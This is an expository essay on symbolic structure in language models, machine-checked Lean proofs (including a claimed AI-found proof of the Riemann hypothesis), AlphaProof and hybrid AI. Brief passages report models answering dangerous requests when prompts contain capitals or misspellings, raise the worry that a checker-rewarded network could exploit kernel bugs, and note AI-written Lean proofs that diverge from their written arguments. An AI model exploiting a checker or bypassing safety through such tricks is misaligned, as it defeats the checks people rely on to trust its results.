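Role–filler binding represents the parts of a sentence. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) concerns another symbolic structure, the hierarchy of categories in which, for example, every eagle is a bird. It builds on the linear representation hypothesis by giving each attribute a direction and a threshold, which together divide the vector space into a region where the attribute is present and one where it is absent. A category is the region where all its attributes are present.

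In this invented example, an animal flies if its first number is at least 0 and lays eggs if its second number is at least 0:

| Animal | Vector | Flies | Lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | (2, 1) | yes | yes |
| bat | (1, −2) | yes | no |
| salmon | (−2, 2) | no | yes |
| dog | (−1, −1) | no | no |

The animals that fly and lay eggs are in the upper right quarter of the plane. This quarter lies inside the half for animals that fly, so the category of flying animals contains the narrower one. Combining the attributes of two categories gives a narrower category, called their "meet". Their "join" is the smallest category that includes both. In this example, the join of eagles and bats is the animals that fly. Mathematicians call a set of categories ordered in this way a lattice.

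The paper tested directions in the vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B with WordNet, a database that arranges words by relations such as "an eagle is a bird". The directions recovered the attributes of words with F1 scores of about 70% to 83%, compared with 45% to 50% for random directions. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found.) GPT-4o wrote the attributes and labelled the words, so some of this agreement may reflect what language models have in common. The paper also proves that thresholds on directions always produce a lattice, but this is not evidence about language models, because any table of yes/no attributes produces one, even if it is filled in at random.

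The models' vectors could also be used to predict which categories contain others, with F1 scores of 57% to 77%, better than a simpler method based on averages in 14 of 15 comparisons. Combining categories worked less well. The meet of "dog" and "wolf" should contain only animals that are both, but the highest-ranked words included "terrier", "beagle" and "spaniel". The join of "horse" and "zebra" included sensible generalisations such as "mammal", but also "stallion". The vectors contain considerable information about categories, but the operations on them are much less reliable than logical "and" and "or".

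### Eliminated, implemented or approximated

The experiments on GPT-OSS count against eliminative connectionism, which treats symbols as at best a rough summary of a network's behaviour. An equation written in terms of words and roles predicts how the model's answers will change when someone edits its activations, which a rough summary could not do.

Implementationists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, can welcome these results because the networks appear to contain the structures they said were necessary. McCoy and colleagues prefer limitivism, an intermediate position that Smolensky proposed in 1988. On this view, networks get closer to being a symbol system as some quantity, such as their size or the amount of training, approaches its limit, but real networks only approximate one. As evidence of approximation, McCoy and colleagues cite the 90.3% success rate of their changes, which would be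 100% in an exact symbol system, and the decoder's better results with the clean vectors.

The success rate is weak support, because a change can also fail if the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted the equation imperfectly. The decoder's results fit limitivism better, though the equation had access to the correct sentence, which may explain part of the difference.

DISCOVER also examines only the structures, not the operations that act on them, although Newell and Simon's definition of a symbol system requires both. GPT-OSS has no built-in tensor product. McCoy and colleagues leave to later research how the model builds these vectors and what its later layers do with them, so for now the evidence for symbol-like representations is stronger than the evidence for symbol-like reasoning.

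In 2025, Griffiths and colleagues used Marr's three levels to argue that symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problem that people and networks have to solve, which is Marr's computational theory. They argued that networks give an increasingly complete account of how minds solve it, at the level of representation and algorithm. Placing symbols at that second level would require new evidence, for example from inside the networks. DISCOVER now provides some such evidence, and McCoy co-wrote both papers.

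Piantadosi and colleagues propose that human concepts are vectors at the level of representation and algorithm, however the brain physically implements them. They think this is compatible with symbols, because vectors can have symbolic structure through binding. Vectors also explain effects that depend on degree. For example, people are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, which makes sense if the vector for "robin" is closer to the vector for "bird".

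The two uses of vectors can conflict. Methods that multiply vectors position by position often start with random vectors, because these are nearly perpendicular and so easy to tell apart. But related concepts need similar vectors. With tensor products, only the roles have to be clearly different, so the vectors for "cats" and "dogs" can be similar, but noise then makes them easier to confuse. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that the mind may use a different projection of the same concept for each task, and they regard this as an open problem.

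### Familiar words in new positions

Experiments have often found that networks do not reliably handle familiar words in new positions, which may count against the idea that they bind words to roles. Kim and Linzen (2020) trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. If a word such as "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject during training, the networks often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

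The tests with withheld pairs do not contradict this, because McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs only when they fitted the equation. The networks had been trained on examples that included them. A network might develop a regular code for the combinations in its training data and still fail on new ones. McCoy and colleagues compare this to word2vec, whose vectors may satisfy king − man + woman ≈ queen, but only because "queen" was in the training text. If the word had been missing, training would never have moved its vector to the right place.

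Training can help networks combine familiar items in new ways. Griffiths and colleagues describe meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks that each require a new combination. Even small networks can then generalise much as people do and make some of the same mistakes. Large language models may get similar practice from the variety of their training text. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure that did not match any sentence in its training data.

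Even so, language models are still less consistent than symbolic programs. In studies that Griffiths and colleagues cite, capital letters or misspellings could lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. Image generators in these studies sometimes gave one object's properties to another. People are not perfectly systematic either. Like language models, they judge an argument's validity partly by whether they believe its conclusion.

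This limits how far tensor products answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who thought minds could not be systematic by accident. In a symbol system, the rules for building expressions guarantee that a system able to represent loves(John,girl) can also represent loves(girl,John). A transformer has no such guarantee, because its design allows a separate unit for every pair. GPT-OSS mostly seems to have learned the more general scheme, at least outside arithmetic, but explaining this requires considering its training as well as its architecture.

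## Machine-checked proofs written by language models

Nothing in a transformer guarantees that its output is true, because a program samples its tokens by probability and a false statement can be as probable as a true one. In mathematics, a separate program can now provide that guarantee by checking every step of a proof that the language model writes in a formal language. The checker applies fixed truth-preserving rules, like those McCarthy intended for the Advice Taker.

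Lean is the most popular of these languages among mathematicians. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes how quickly the work has changed. People needed about 20 work-years to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In 2026 Anthropic's AI translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

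### A three-line proof

This Lean theorem is modus ponens, with P for "the battery is flat" and Q for "the lamp is dark":

```
theorem lamp (P Q : Prop) (h1 : P → Q) (h2 : P) : Q := by
  apply h1
  exact h2
```

The first line contains the premises and, after the last colon, the conclusion. P and Q are propositions, h1 is a proof of "if P then Q", and h2 is a proof of P. The other two lines are instructions, called tactics, and Lean shows what remains to be proved after each one:

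| Line | Remaining goal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| theorem … | Q | this is the conclusion |
| apply h1 | P | h1 gives Q once there is a proof of P |
| exact h2 | none | h2 is a proof of P |

Lean uses the tactics to build a single expression, h1 h2, called the proof term. Lean's logic treats a proposition as a type, like "whole number" in other programming languages, and a proof as an item of that type. The premise h1 is then a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, and modus ponens means applying that function.

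A small program called the kernel works out the type of the whole term and compares it with the conclusion, Q. Since h1 takes a proof of P and h2 is one, h1 h2 is a proof of Q. In the invalid inference from the dark lamp to the flat battery, h2 would be a proof of Q and the goal would be P. The kernel would reject the same term, because h1 cannot take a proof of Q.

A proof can also use theorems from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, which has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines, according to Hales. An author who has not finished a step can write "sorry" in its place. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, calls this a universal proof, because it can be used to prove any statement, even a false one. Anyone checking a finished proof therefore has to make sure it doesn't depend on "sorry".

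### When the kernel itself is wrong

Mistakes in the tactics don't put the result at risk, because the kernel checks the term they produce. A mistake in the kernel is more serious. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem. The kernel accepted it because of a bug, and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it too. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, and knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

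Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), partly answers this in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. He explains that the false proof depended on two unrelated bugs, one in the kernel and one in nanoda, and that the nanoda bug had been fixed a week before anyone reported the kernel bug. His team had a fix for the kernel one hour after the report. An AI system then found more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

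Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wanted a proof checker that nobody would have to take on trust. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how he wrote con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. That proof assumes, as most mathematicians do, that set theory is consistent.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Con-leche was new when it received its most famous task. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for s above 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The points where the function is 0 determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. In the notation of the airport problem, the hypothesis is:

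zeta(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, s ≠ 1 → the real part of s is ½

The function is also 0 at the negative even numbers, but these zeros are easy to find and the hypothesis excludes them. The function has no finite value at 1.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The argument derives from a method that Stepanov used for a similar problem about curves over finite fields. Stepanov's method uses polynomials with zeros of high multiplicity, such as the triple zero of x³ at x = 0. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this multiplicity. Alpöge guided the work to a promising setting and credits Claude with the decisive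 idea of imitating multiplicity with a very long chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another.

Claude did much of the mathematical discovery and, with Alpöge, put the argument into Lean. Lean's kernel only checked whether each finished term had the right type. McCarthy's design had left open how to choose premises. Here a neural network chose most of them, and the symbolic rules confirmed that each step followed.

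### Checking 17 million lines

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had run four kinds of check:

| Check | What it would reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | broken or missing code | no errors |
| List the axioms used | hidden assumptions, including "sorry" | only Lean's three standard axioms |
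| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement | an altered definition | exact match in two separate tools |
| Run several kernels on the exported proof | a bug in one kernel | the official kernel and several others accepted it |

The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche in just over three minutes on 64. Alpöge and Claude had taken about six weeks to find the proof.

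Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the main checks from the published files. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports no errors in the hypothesis or the four accompanying theorems, which include the same claim for the wider family of Dirichlet L-functions. Both he and Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The checkers are ordinary programs that anyone can run again, so the verdict is not Claude's own opinion.

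On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein's team checked it with six kernels, and all six accepted it. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the original proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs.

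### Why a person must read the statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c solve aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A programmer might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

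Someone would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. Suppose the programmer accidentally requires a to be both greater than 0 and less than 1. No whole number meets this condition, and an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Every kernel would therefore accept a very short proof that shows nothing about Fermat's equation.

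Checking a formal statement can take a lot of work. One formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked its most unusual groups. He also found that about 38 of the roughly 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

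The Riemann hypothesis was a much easier case. Its formal statement takes only a few lines and was already in Mathlib, thanks to a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Experts had examined the statement before any proof existed, so it could not have been written to suit one.

Lean may not confirm a written proof even when one exists. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two arguments do not correspond. Because an AI has to produce code that compiles, it can repair or replace a faulty step along the way. The formal theorem is still proved, but a reader cannot rely on the written argument. Alpöge published no written proof, so this mismatch could not arise, but readers had no written argument to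 follow. Rubinstein has since drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it fully proves yet.

### AlphaProof and the checker as reward

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, from 2024, used Lean to train a neural network as well as to check its results. A language model first translated about a million mathematics problems into Lean. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but a badly translated problem is still a problem that a network can practise on. Training then repeated a loop:

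1. The network reads the current goal and suggests several tactics.
2. Lean tries each one and returns either the new goals or an error.
3. A search program follows the most promising branches.
4. If a branch has no goals left and Lean accepts the proof, the network trains on its steps and becomes more likely to suggest similar ones.

In the lamp proof, "exact h2" as a first step would produce an error, because h2 is a proof of P and the goal is Q. "Apply h1" would change the goal to P, and "exact h2" would then finish the proof and earn the reward. No person has to grade the proofs, and a persuasive but invalid argument earns no reward. But the network also gets no reward to learn from when it cannot solve a problem. AlphaProof therefore generated many variants of the hardest problems, some of them easier, and trained on those first.

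AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A second system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored high enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days. According to a timeline on Lean's website, *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on the result in November 2025.

A network that gets its reward from a checker could also learn to exploit the checker's bugs. Breitner wrote con-leche partly because of this worry, although he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such bugs without being asked.

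### The argument for hybrid systems

Systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs are called hybrid or neurosymbolic. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for them since the 1990s because he thinks networks do not reliably learn rules that apply to every possible value of a variable. In one of his examples, a simple network trained to copy binary numbers that all end in 0 outputs 1110 when given 1111.

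The network makes this mistake because the last input unit was always 0 in training, so backpropagation never changed the weights from it, and the last output unit learned to give 0 whatever the input. A symbolic rule that copies x works for any x. Transformers do not fail in quite this way, because they apply the same weights at every position, but Marcus argues that the general problem remains. He sees AlphaProof, and chatbots that run code to get their answers, as evidence that the field is moving towards hybrids.

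The usual reply is that today's general models only call symbolic tools. Claude writes Lean one token at a time, as it writes English, and runs the checker much as a mathematician would. Using the checker no more makes Claude a hybrid than using a calculator makes a mathematician one. In 2025, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without Lean.

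The reply is right about architecture, since the Riemann proof did not need a network with logical rules built into it, which is what many advocates of hybrids have tried to design. But Marcus was concerned about reliability, and the symbolic part was essential for that. Without a kernel to check the proof, mathematicians would have had little reason to believe it, because Alpöge himself had not mastered large parts of the argument and a written version had run to more than 250,000 pages.

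### AlexNot, a program without a neural network

AlexNot, from 2026, tests how much can be done with symbols alone. Case and Danger ran it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated rule is applied, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so a programmer cannot write the rules down in advance.

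AlexNot searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid with few errors. It varies and combines candidate programs over many rounds, with simple pattern-matchers to suggest where to look. In an invented example with single rows of numbers, 1 0 0 becomes 0 0 1, and 2 2 0 becomes 0 2 2:

| Candidate program | Errors | Length | Result for 3 0 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| reverse the row | 0 | short | 4 0 3 |
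| move everything two places right | 1 | short | 0 0 3 |
| list both pairs from memory | 0 | long | none |

The first program wins because it is both short and correct. A person can read it and see why AlexNot gave its answer.

AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles (13.33%) at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle, or less than half a cent for the whole set. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. ARC Prize normally tests commercial models on unpublished puzzles, so the two scores probably come from different sets, but that is very unlikely to explain a gap of more than 80 percentage points.

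Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. They also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the benchmark's 2025 contest. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which they report is better than either system alone. This supports hybrids at the very low budgets the contest allows, but GPT-6.2 Astra's score is three times as high.
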